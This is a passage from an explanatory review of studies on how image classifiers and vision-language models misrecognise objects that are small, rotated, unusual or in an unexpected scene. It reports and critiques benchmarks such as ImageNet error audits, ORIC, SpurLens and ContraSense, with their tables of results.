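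Fatima and colleagues conclude that existing repairs fail because they ignore the object's size and position. This is true of the special methods, which added little or nothing to ordinary fine-tuning. But an even mix of training pictures helped more than either method. Ordinary fine-tuning on that mix produced the "after" columns in the table, which average 62.2% on the hard pictures and 75.1% on the easy ones.

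In the same columns, after training on the even mix, a random background lowered accuracy on centred objects by only 2 points at the largest size and 8 at the smallest. Going from the largest size to the smallest still reduced it by 15 points on the object's own background and 21 on a random one. Training removed most of the harm from the background but much less of the harm from small size. An object in a box 56 pixels wide has lost a lot of detail that no amount of training can restore. This is good evidence that a lack of information about the object causes some failures by itself.

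The improvement on random backgrounds may not carry over to ordinary photographs. The training and test pictures all contained a sharp-edged rectangle in one of two places, and the network could have learned to detect that outline, which a lamp in the corner of a real room doesn't have.

Stronger alteration of the training pictures didn't help either. Fatima and colleagues compared a plainly trained ResNet-50 with one whose training included CutMix and other popular alterations. The second model was 4 points more accurate on ordinary photographs but 10 points less accurate, at 36.4%, on the largest objects in the corner of random backgrounds. CutMix had also seemed to increase reliance on the background in UrbanCars.

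Training on small and off-centre objects may lead networks to rely on context. Fatima and colleagues found a weak tendency for classes with such objects to remain identifiable to a network after the object was removed. Of the 1,000 classes, balance beam has the smallest objects and volleyball the least centred, and both are among the 15 classes in Hard ImageNet.

### Rotated objects with nothing behind them

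ObjectNet varied rotation together with the room and the viewpoint. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* varied only rotation. It showed three-dimensional computer models of 51 ImageNet objects, each in upright and rotated poses, with no background, so context can't explain any difference in accuracy between the poses.

The researchers rendered 180 random rotations of each object and ran them through EfficientNet, one of the networks most tolerant of odd poses. For each object they picked one unusual pose that EfficientNet recognised and, where possible, one that it didn't. This gave 51 upright images and 96 rotated ones, 45 of which EfficientNet had misclassified. People and networks then chose between two names for each image, the correct one and a wrong one that EfficientNet had favoured, so guessing would score 50%.

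| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

The classifiers recognised the upright models almost perfectly, so the artificial look of the images was not the problem. They also scored between 91% and 100% when the objects were turned by only 10 degrees.

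The 67.1% understates how well the classifiers would do on random poses, because a similar network, EfficientNet, had already misclassified nearly half of the rotated images. The five classifiers averaged 80.0% on the poses that EfficientNet had recognised and 54.2% on the others. In an earlier test, EfficientNet had failed on 14.5% of random poses. Weighting the two scores in that proportion gives an estimated average of roughly 76% on random poses. That is still more than 20 points below people, who did about equally well on both kinds of pose.

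The obvious explanation is that training photos show objects from few angles. People rarely photograph a lawnmower from underneath, for example. The earlier test supports this explanation. Networks trained on tilted pictures did well on objects tilted in the plane of the picture, but not on objects turned to show another side, which tilting a photograph can't reveal.

A large training set alone did not solve the problem. SWAG, the best of the five classifiers, was trained on 3.6 billion images and scored 70.1% on the rotated objects. More photographs add few unusual views if people keep photographing things the right way up.

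Turning an object can also hide part of it. Many of the hardest images had the object's long side pointing at the viewer, or hid a telling detail such as the face of a watch. In these cases, it is hard to tell whether the difficulty comes from the unusual pose or from too little of the object being visible. But people given unlimited time were right on almost every image, so enough of the object was usually visible to choose between two names. This doesn't show that they could have named the objects without being offered the answer. Someone who sees only a tangle of metal legs may recognise a stretcher once "stretcher" appears as an option.

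### How long people need

In the timed conditions, people saw each image for 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed immediately by half a second of flickering coloured squares to interrupt further processing. At 40 milliseconds, people were about as accurate as the classifiers on rotated objects. Their accuracy was 8 points lower than with unlimited time on upright objects, and 29 points lower on rotated ones. With no time limit, they took two seconds on average to answer.

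People therefore seem to need extra processing for a rotated object, and the researchers suggest three possible forms. The brain may gather more evidence over time. Signals may pass back and forth between its visual areas, a process that earlier work also links to recognising partly hidden objects. Signals may also pass between the visual areas and other parts of the brain, such as those that direct eye movements. This third process probably starts only after about 150 milliseconds, so it can't explain why people already did much better at 150 milliseconds than at 40. An ordinary image classifier does none of this, because it makes one pass through a fixed number of layers however hard the picture is.

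The classifiers tended to fail on the same images as each other, and these were mostly not the ones that people failed on when they saw them for 40 milliseconds. All five classifiers called the stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while people mostly got it right. People had trouble with a jellyfish that could pass for a lampshade at a glance, but every classifier recognised it. The researchers suspect that people go by overall structure and classifiers by details, but they base this only on looking through examples.

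Gemini 1.5 Flash matched people who had no time limit, and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close with 96.6%. Difficulty with odd poses is therefore not inherent to artificial systems. It is unclear why Gemini did so much better than Claude 3 Opus, which scored 45.8%. The researchers suggest that Gemini may have compared each name with the image, as people can, or that it may have been trained on different data.

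These vision-language models date from 2024, and two later studies of rotation don't show whether current models can name a teapot on its side. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open-source models correctly judged whether an object had rotated in 84.2% of cases on average. When asked to judge roughly how far, they scored 39.2%, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 88.9% for people. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2025) examined what different layers of vision transformers encode about rotated shapes. Intermediate layers did better than the final ones, and the tasks became harder with more complex rotations and more occlusion. A network may therefore hold information about an object's geometry that its last layers lose.

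### Unusual forms

ImageNet-X has three factors for unusual objects: texture (a sheared sheep), shape, and subcategory (a minivan among cars). Texture had the highest error ratio for both the vision transformer (2.1) and a ResNet-50 (2.5). The whole object may be visible and in its usual place in these photographs, so the errors suggest that the training images show too little variety within each class.

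The same three factors correlated most strongly with errors on ObjectNet, at between 0.96 and 0.98. Models that make relatively many mistakes on sheared sheep and minivans also make relatively many on chairs lying in bathrooms. These correlations are weaker evidence of a shared cause than they appear, because error ratios tend to rise with overall accuracy and so would be correlated even if the errors had different causes.

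Wrong labels also complicate this evidence. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that the original labels were most often wrong for the same kinds of photograph on which the models did badly. A person labelling a sheared sheep may also mistake it for something else. If so, some of the network's apparent failures on unusual forms are correct answers marked as errors because the label is wrong.

### What faulty labels do

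A faulty label can make a correct answer look wrong, or it can cause the network to learn the wrong answer. Vasudevan and colleagues found a natural experiment on the second problem. Of the 50,000 validation photographs, 797 also appear in the training set, pixel for pixel, each with a different label.

When they removed the duplicates and trained a ResNet-50 again, its top-1 accuracy on these 797 photographs rose from 26.9% to 40.2%, while its overall accuracy stayed at 76.0%. The conflicting labels had therefore caused about 100 errors. The new score was still far below the network's average, probably because most of these photographs show several objects or belong to classes that are hard to tell apart. When any acceptable class counted as correct, accuracy was about 80% with the duplicates and 82% without them.

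Training labels can also create the reliance on context described in earlier sections. A large vision transformer classified a photograph as "dishwasher" when there was no dishwasher in it. Vasudevan and colleagues looked up the ten most similar training photographs and found that eight showed cluttered dishes with no machine in view. The comparison implies that those eight were labeled "dishwasher". If so, the network learned to associate cluttered dishes with that label from its training data.

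The same model also called a hammer a shovel. The hammer stood upright outdoors, as did the shovels in all ten of the most similar training photographs. Vasudevan and colleagues classify the error as a spurious correlation, with the outdoor setting as the misleading cue. But no other hammer in the validation set stands upright or is even outdoors, so the training photographs may have included few hammers in that position, and such narrow coverage would explain the error just as well.

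### How a panel sorted the errors

The 378 genuine mistakes that Vasudevan and colleagues counted fell into four categories, whose shares stand in the first section. Five reviewers assigned the categories by looking at each photograph, the network's answer and the acceptable classes:

- A fine-grained error confuses two similar classes, such as a wall clock and a sundial.
- An out-of-vocabulary error names the nearest available class for an object that ImageNet has no class for, such as a chinchilla.
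- For a spurious correlation, the named object is absent but its usual surroundings are there, or the answer bears no resemblance to anything acceptable.
- A non-prototypical error concerns an unusual example of the right class that looks somewhat like the class the network chose.

The reviewers discussed every case they disagreed on, and they acknowledge that some errors could belong in more than one category. The share of errors in each category was fairly similar for a second model, Greedy Soups, which combines the weights of several trained networks. Of its 249 errors, 69.1% were fine-grained, 10.4% out-of-vocabulary, 12.9% spurious and 7.6% non-prototypical.

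They also judged that about 40% of the first model's mistakes would be obvious to anyone who knew the classes. Across all classes, both models (97.8% and 98.6%) were more accurate than the best human labeller (97.4%). On inanimate objects, however, the labeller (99.0%) was slightly more accurate than the models (98.1% and 98.8%).

### How a program sorted them

A panel can't review hundreds of models by hand. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, wrote a program to do the sorting and applied it to 962 of them. It checks the mildest explanations first and stops at the first that fits:

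1. It accepts an answer that includes the labelled class, such as "tusker" for an African elephant, and any answer that names another object in the picture.
2. It calls the error fine-grained if the answer and an acceptable label belong to the same group of easily confused classes. Peychev and colleagues drew up 161 such groups by hand.
3. To detect objects outside the class list, it finds the ten most similar training photographs. If one belongs to the same group as the answer, CLIP chooses among possible names for the object, and the error counts as out-of-vocabulary if the best name isn't an ImageNet class.
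4. It calls the error non-prototypical if the panel had put the photograph in that category.
5. It calls the error a spurious correlation if the wrong answer and an acceptable label often appear in the same photographs.

Any remaining error counts as an unexplained failure. The first step alone removed up to 60% of the apparent errors, depending on the model, because the model had named another acceptable object in the picture.

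Fine-grained confusion explained up to 88% of the remaining errors on living things but at most 50% of those on man-made objects. In the best models, spurious correlations were the second-largest source of errors on man-made objects, explaining up to 15% of them. This share grew as models became more accurate, but such errors did not necessarily become more common, since other kinds of error were disappearing.

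More accurate models had fewer unexplained failures, and the number fell faster for models trained on larger datasets. The number of non-prototypical errors showed no such clear trend, possibly because of how the program finds them. It uses a list from a panel that reviewed only the mistakes of two very accurate models. If both models recognised an unusual whistle, it isn't on the list, and a weaker model's error on it counts as something else.

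### Why the co-occurrence rule miscounts

Peychev and colleagues built their rule for spurious correlations from 6,622 photographs with more than one acceptable label. They recorded which labels appeared together, then dropped pairs that appeared only once and pairs from the same group of similar classes, leaving 1,019 pairs. The rule applies, for example, when a network labels a photograph of a ski mask in front of mountains "ski", although no skis are visible.

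The rule uses only the names of the two classes, not what in the picture led to the answer. Suppose "sock" and "shoe" are a listed pair, and a network calls a thick grey sock on a plain table a shoe. The program would count this as a spurious correlation, even though nothing in the surroundings suggests a shoe and the error must have come from the sock itself. The rule can also miss real spurious correlations. Grass, water and faces have no classes of their own, so it can detect their influence only if some other labelled object happens to form a listed pair with the answer. It also misses pairs of objects that appeared together only once in those 6,622 photographs.

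Peychev and colleagues compared their program with the panel on the 378 mistakes.

| Panel's category | Errors | Program chose the same | Program chose another | Program found no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | 242 | 192 | 25 | 25 |
| Out-of-vocabulary | 54 | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| Non-prototypical | 30 | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Spurious correlation | 52 | 7 | 22 | 23 |

Peychev and colleagues report that the program agreed with the panel on 73.1% of errors, excluding the unexplained ones. Most of this agreement comes from fine-grained errors. The program found only 7 of the 52 errors that the panel attributed to spurious correlations, and it put 24 others in that category. The panel isn't always right either. When Peychev and colleagues reviewed the 85 errors that the program and the panel had categorized differently, they clearly preferred the panel's choice for only 32.

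The 15% figure for artefacts is therefore the share of errors that fit a list of common pairs. It could overestimate or underestimate how often context misleads the best models.

### Errors that neither audit counts

Both audits cover errors in which context suggests a wrong answer. Peychev and colleagues say they leave out the reverse case, in which a network misses an object because its usual context is absent. The panel had no category for it. If a network failed to recognise sunglasses on a table and answered "loudspeaker", the panel would probably have called the error spurious or non-prototypical, depending on how much the two objects looked alike. If it failed to recognise lipstick without its tube and named another cosmetic, both audits would class the error as fine-grained. The wrong answer does not indicate that a face or a tube would have corrected it.

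An audit of errors also can't include photographs that the network classified correctly only because of the context. The network would misclassify the object in these photographs if someone moved it out of that context, and ordinary test sets contain far more of them than photographs of objects shown alone.

Neither audit would assign the covered sock to an error category, because both accept any class present in the picture and so count "shoe" as correct. This is fair when testing whether the network can name something in the photograph, but it omits a failure that matters to someone who needs to know whether the network can find the sock.

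## Vision-language models asked about objects in the wrong scene

A user can ask a vision-language model whether the image with the covered sock contains a sock. The model can answer yes for both the sock and the shoe, so it avoids the forced choice that causes trouble for ImageNet classifiers. It can still miss a sock that is there, or report an absent sock because the rest of the image makes one likely.

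### Matching names and answering questions

CLIP has one network for images and another for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and an image's score for a class is the cosine similarity between its list and the list for a phrase such as "a photo of an albatross". Training on web photographs and their captions raises the scores of true pairs and lowers the scores of mismatched ones. Like a class label, a caption doesn't show which pixels belong to the object. If most photographs with captions about albatrosses also show the sea, both the bird and the sea help to identify the right caption, so CLIP learns to associate the sea with the bird's name.

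In *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025) derive this effect from CLIP's training objective. The more often an object and a scene occur together relative to chance, the more strongly training links the scene's appearance to the object's name. This may help explain the gaps that Gairola and colleagues found for CLIP and OpenCLIP on COCO, and CLIP's drop in accuracy as backgrounds become less likely.

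Other vision-language models answer in words. *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2026) describes one of them, LLaVA 1.5. Its image network divides the picture into a 24-by-24 grid and turns each square into a list of numbers. A language model takes these lists and the question as input and writes the answer. Some of what the language model has already learned about kitchens, such as that ovens belong there, comes from text rather than pictures.

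### Subtracting the background from CLIP's score

Peng and colleagues tried to remove the context's influence without retraining CLIP. They write its representation of an image as

f(image) = e(x) + e(z) + r(x, z) + η,

where e(x) comes from the object, e(z) from the context, r(x, z) from their particular combination, and η is what remains. The score for a class is then a sum of four matching parts, one of which belongs to the context alone. CLIP doesn't supply the parts separately, so the method estimates them:

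1. It works out how much each patch of the image contributed to the final representation.
2. It compares each patch's contribution with every class name. A patch that matches some class well counts mostly as object, and one that matches none counts mostly as background.
3. It averages the patches, weighted by how much they count as background, to represent the background alone.
4. It subtracts a multiple of the background's score from the image's score for each class: S(image, c) − λ × S.

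If a pond scores highly for "waterbird" by itself, the method lowers the "waterbird" score of any picture with that pond, whichever bird the picture shows. It then mixes the object's representation with those of many other scenes, subtracts the scores of those scenes, and averages the results to estimate how CLIP would classify the object if it were somewhere else.

The table gives results for one size of CLIP, ViT-B/16, with text descriptions as the source of the other scenes.

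| Test | CLIP | Calibrated CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, average | 77.2% | 89.5% |
| Waterbirds, worst combination | 50.9% | 67.1% |
| UrbanCars, usual background and object | 82.0% | 89.6% |
| UrbanCars, odd background | 37.2% | 48.0% |
| UrbanCars, odd co-occurring object | 70.0% | 78.0% |

When the scenes came from other images in the same batch, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background in Waterbirds rose to 82.7%. The method also narrowed a gap between COCO photographs of men and women from 6.2 points to 0.8.

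Most of calibrated CLIP's gain on UrbanCars seems to be a general improvement, with only a small reduction in reliance on the background. Accuracy rose by 7.6 points even on images with nothing odd in them, so the gap between usual and odd backgrounds only narrowed from 44.8 points to 41.6. On odd backgrounds, calibrated CLIP still did slightly worse than guessing between the two types of car.

The method would also do little to help identify the sock if "shoe" is on the list of classes. The patches that show the shoe match that class name well, so the method counts them as object and doesn't subtract them. Similarly, where CLIP has learned to match water strongly with "waterbird", the method counts the water as partly bird and removes less of it.

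### How ORIC picks its questions

In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), a different group from the makers of UrbanCars, designed a test to make models both miss objects that are present and report objects that are absent. They first tried 50 questions from POPE, an existing test of whether models report absent objects. Four models had F1 scores of 96% to 100% when the questions suited the scene, such as whether a baseball field contains a bat. The researchers then kept the same photographs and correct answers but asked about different objects, such as a vehicle at the same field, and the scores fell to between 58% and 61%.

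Li and colleagues argue that low-level visual difficulty can't explain the drop, because the photographs were identical. But the objects differed, and some of the new ones may have been harder to see in any scene.

For the main test, they wrote 1,000 questions about objects that are present but unexpected. They took COCO photographs and ranked the labelled classes in each by area. Classes below the median were candidate targets, and the larger ones served as the context. GPT-5 was given the names of the larger objects, without the picture, and judged whether each candidate was likely to be there. The questions were about the candidates it judged unlikely.

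Another 1,000 questions are about objects that are absent but expected. For each photograph, CLIP found the most similar other photograph and scored the names of the absent objects against it. The questions use the best matches. In one example, the top three were an oven, a microwave and a spoon.

Li and colleagues worded each question in four ways, including "Is there {object} in the image?" and "Have you noticed {object} in the image?", and averaged the results. They also tested two detectors, counting any box with a confidence of at least 25% as a yes.

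A manual check of 300 questions found six (2%) that were faulty. Some had wrong COCO labels, and in others the object suited or clashed with the scene less than intended. Another 125 were rated borderline, so the test contains many mildly surprising objects as well as clearly out-of-place ones, such as a train in an office.

### Misses and false reports

The revised version of *ORIC* covers 18 vision-language models and the two detectors. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision answered no to every question, while Fuyu-8B and Chameleon-7B answered yes to over 99% of them. The table shows eight of the others. A miss is a wrong "no" about a present object, and a false report is a wrong "yes" about an absent one.

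| Model | Misses | False reports |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25.5% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5 | 29.1% | 13.4% |
| InternVL3-9B | 28.5% | 17.7% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 18.4% | 31.2% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-13B | 18.5% | 32.4% |
| GLM-4v-9B | 61.8% | 8.4% |
| OWLv2 (detector) | 36.9% | 18.6% |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro (detector) | 8.3% | 44.9% |

The published breakdown for GPT-5 is inconsistent, so its rate of false reports here is calculated from its overall score.

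Models that miss few objects tend to report many absent ones, partly because models differ in how readily they answer yes. GLM-4v-9B rarely reports absent objects but misses most of the objects that are present. A low rate of either error alone therefore doesn't show that a model recognizes objects well.

Comparing these results with those for randomly chosen objects shows the effect of context more clearly. Qwen3-VL missed 17.1% of present objects chosen at random and 25.7% of unexpected ones. Its false reports rose more steeply, from 2.9% for random absent objects to 16.1% for expected ones. GPT-5 followed the same pattern, with misses rising from 18.5% to 28.1% and false reports from 3.9% to 15.6%.

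The rise in misses could be partly due to size, since the targets come from the smaller half of the objects in each photograph. Small objects make up 44.8% of *ORIC*'s targets and 27.6% of POPE's. But when Li and colleagues compared objects in the same size band, models still did worse on *ORIC*. GPT-5 found 94.3% of the large objects in POPE and 84.3% of those in *ORIC*. For small objects, it found 78.2% in POPE and 67.9% in *ORIC*. Size therefore can't account for the whole difference, although the bands are broad and the objects may also differ in how much of them is visible.

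An object's size in the image can't explain false reports of it, because the object isn't there. The log-odds formula from the start of the report may explain why so many of these reports involve objects that are expected in the scene. Failing to see a ball on a baseball field is only weak evidence that there isn't one, because a ball may cover just a few pixels. Suppose, using invented numbers, that seeing no ball favours "no" by 5 to 1, while the field favours "yes" by 20 to 1. Together they favour "yes" by 4 to 1, so the model will report a ball.

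Some false reports may have a cause other than the scene. CLIP gives higher scores to names that suit the scene, but also to names of things that look like something in it. In the early trial, one question was whether a photograph of a cow contained a sheep. A model that answers yes may have misclassified the cow as a sheep because the two look similar, which could happen without any influence from the field around the cow.

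GPT-5 helped to choose the unexpected objects, which might have put it at a disadvantage but doesn't seem to have hurt its results much. Every object was one that GPT-5 judged unexpected from the names alone, and another model might have judged some of them quite natural. Compared with random objects, GPT-5's misses rose by 9.6 points, between Qwen3-VL's 8.7 and InternVL3's 12.1.

### Training on 600 questions

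Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 questions of the same kind, half about present objects and half about absent ones, using different COCO photographs. The model answered each question eight times, writing out its reasoning each time. Each answer earned one point for being correct and one for following the required format. Training made the higher-scoring answers in each group of eight more likely.

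The overall F1 score rose from 79.6% to 82.8%. Most of the improvement came from false reports, which fell from 15.3% to 10.2%, while misses fell only from 25.5% to 24.1%. The training therefore taught the model to reject absent objects that fit the scene but did little to help it find unexpected ones that were present.

The benefit partly carried over to other tests. F1 rose from 87.5% to 90.5% on 200 questions from AMBER, a test about objects, their properties and their relations, but hardly changed on 200 questions about illusions and figures. Li and colleagues didn't train a second copy on 600 ordinary questions for comparison, so some or all of the gain might come from extra practice with yes-or-no answers rather than from the unusual cases.

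### Searching for the most misleading companion

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) measured both errors with photographs sorted by their contents. For each object, GPT-4 suggests up to 32 things that often appear with it, and a detector ranks the photographs by how clearly they show each one. The researchers then compare a model's answers on photographs from the two ends of each ranking. The method resembles the spuriosity rankings described earlier, but it doesn't need people to judge the features.

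Llama-3.2 recognised fire hydrants in 96% of the street scenes that contained them, but in 83% of the unusual settings, such as warehouses. It also reported hydrants in street scenes that had none seven times as often as in random pictures that had none. On COCO, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 88.0% on photographs with the most influential companion to 67.6% on those without it. False reports were 26 times as frequent when the companion was present.

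These figures describe the strongest companion for each class, which Hosseini and colleagues chose after measuring the gap for every suggestion. Picking the largest of many gaps exaggerates the effect, as with the ranked rooms in ObjectNet. They found the gaps were larger than those from random rankings, so chance doesn't explain all of it, but 20 points is probably too high for a typical companion.

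The hydrant result also casts doubt on Llama's score in *ORIC*, because a model that always answers "no" could not have recognised 96% of the hydrants. The two studies may have used different versions of Llama-3.2 or different prompts, and either difference could make the model answer "no" regardless of what its image network detects.

### From one object to the scene

Models can also often infer a scene from a single object. Vilas and colleagues cut 2,392 objects out of photographs, placed each alone on grey, and asked two models which of eight scenes it came from. LLaVA 1.5 chose the right scene 58.6% of the time and InternVL3.5 53.4%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Many of the errors were reasonable, such as choosing another room where the object appears. When any scene that contained the object somewhere in the dataset counted as correct, both models scored about 85%.

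Objects found mostly in one kind of scene were the best clues to the scene. Both models also inferred the scene fairly often after misnaming the object (41.8% of the time for LLaVA and 31.0% for InternVL). A model can therefore infer a kitchen from a stove it doesn't recognise, and that inference could then make it more likely to predict an oven. Vilas and colleagues tested only the first step, from object to scene.

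They also asked the models to name the object with and without its scene.

| Model | Object in its scene | Object alone on grey |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | 62% | 71% |
| InternVL3.5 | 91% | 76% |

Vilas and colleagues conclude that the background distracts LLaVA and helps InternVL. The design of the question could also explain both results. Each wrong option was an object typical of one of the other seven scenes, so a model that recognised a kitchen could choose the kitchen object from the scene alone. But the question didn't specify which object it was about, and a full photograph could contain more than one of the options. Removing the scene removed both the hint and the ambiguity, which may have affected the two models to different degrees.

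### ContraSense and its strict score

In *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) built a test, ContraSense, from pictures of things people would rarely photograph, such as a wooden boat in a bathroom or a black banana. GPT-4.1 wrote the captions and questions, and an image generator drew the pictures. Five people reviewed 18,000 candidates, removed those with mismatched pictures or questions that gave away the answer, and corrected others. This left 4,698 questions, six per picture, which implies 783 pictures.

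The six questions cover the object's class, colour and number, whether it is counterintuitive, how two objects relate, and which description fits the strange part of the picture. Each has five options. A model gets credit for a picture only if it answers all six correctly.

| | Strange pictures | Ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96.0% | Not reported |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.0% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.0% | 92.0% |
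| GPT-4o | 52.1% | 85.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 36.9% | 79.2% |

The strict scoring makes errors look more common than they are. If the six answers were independent and equally difficult, GPT-4.1 would score 60% by getting about 92% of individual questions right. The gap between people and models is still large, and GPT-4.1 may even have had an advantage because it wrote the questions.

Objects in the wrong place were among the easier cases. GPT-4.1 scored 62.3% on pictures with an unlikely setting and 45.5% on those where an object's state or function was wrong, such as burning ice. Lin and colleagues suggest that a clash between object and scene is easier to notice. Several of the questions also ask about the strange object directly, and it may be easier for a model to say that a boat in a bathroom is strange than to find an unexpected object without being asked about it.

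On a smaller set of questions whose answers contradict expectation, GPT-4.1 named the object's class correctly only 46.0% of the time. The published percentages are consistent with a set of only 63 questions, so this estimate is rough.

### Errors that come from words

When Lin and colleagues replaced the ordinary pictures with noise, the models still averaged over 95% on the commonsense questions, so they could answer most of them from the text alone. This makes the ordinary pictures a poor baseline, because one of their six questions hardly requires a picture. Some of GPT-4.1's 26-point drop on the strange pictures must come from losing questions it could answer without the picture.

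On multiple-choice questions, the models also tended to choose A and C and avoid E, regardless of what the options said. Lin and colleagues think they avoided E because training data contains few questions with a fifth option. The scoring program may also have inflated the count for A, because it recorded A whenever it couldn't find a letter in the reply.

In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) measured each model's language habits separately. They collected 4,500 pictures of rare but possible situations, such as a boy writing the wrong answer to a sum, and paired each with a four-option question. Each model first answered without the picture. If that answer was wrong for the picture, the researchers then showed the model the picture and counted how often it kept its answer.

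Their test includes the newest proprietary models in any of these studies. GPT-5.5 kept its original answer in 26.0% of these cases, Gemini 3 Flash in 28.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 30.4%, so models released after GPT-5 still sometimes answer from expectation. The questions cover arithmetic, customs and physical properties as well as objects, so these rates don't measure how often the models would miss a train in an office.

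In Ma and colleagues' overall results, the largest model in each family resisted expectations better than the smallest. In the InternVL3.5 family, for example, the share of kept answers fell from 51.5% for the smallest model to 30.0% for the largest. Their statement that larger models are no better at resisting expectations holds only for some categories of question.

Qwen3-VL-8B did worse when asked to reason step by step. Its share of kept answers rose from 42.7% to 47.7%, while asking it to concentrate on the image lowered the share only slightly, to 40.6%. In *ORIC*, step-by-step reasoning also slightly raised the model's false reports, from 15.3% to 17.7%. Writing out the reasons may give the model more opportunity to use general knowledge about offices and kitchens.

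The best evidence that language habits cause some of the errors comes from training on text alone. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on sentences describing rare but real exceptions to its strongest predictions. The share of kept answers fell to 35.1%, and accuracy on the questions it couldn't answer without the picture rose from 51.3% to 59.0%. The model received no new images, so learning what is possible must have changed how it used the pictures. However, Claude Opus 4.7 generated both the training sentences and the ideas for the test pictures, so some of the gain may come from overlap between them.

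Language can't be the only source of the bias, because Hosseini and colleagues found the same kind of bias in the image network's output, before the language model had processed it. When they removed the parts of that output that corresponded to the object, models still often reported the object. This result is weaker evidence of reliance on context, because the remaining parts may carry traces of the object, as background patches did in the pasted pictures of *How Far Is Too Far?*

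*ORIC*'s four wordings help rule out errors caused by a particular phrase, and many errors persisted across all four. But all four are yes-or-no questions that name the object, so they don't show what a model would mention unprompted. They don't cover the running examples, because COCO has no class for socks or lipstick. A question about lipstick would have to make clear whether painted lips count. "Is this person wearing lipstick?" makes clear that they do, but it gives the model a reason to expect lipstick.
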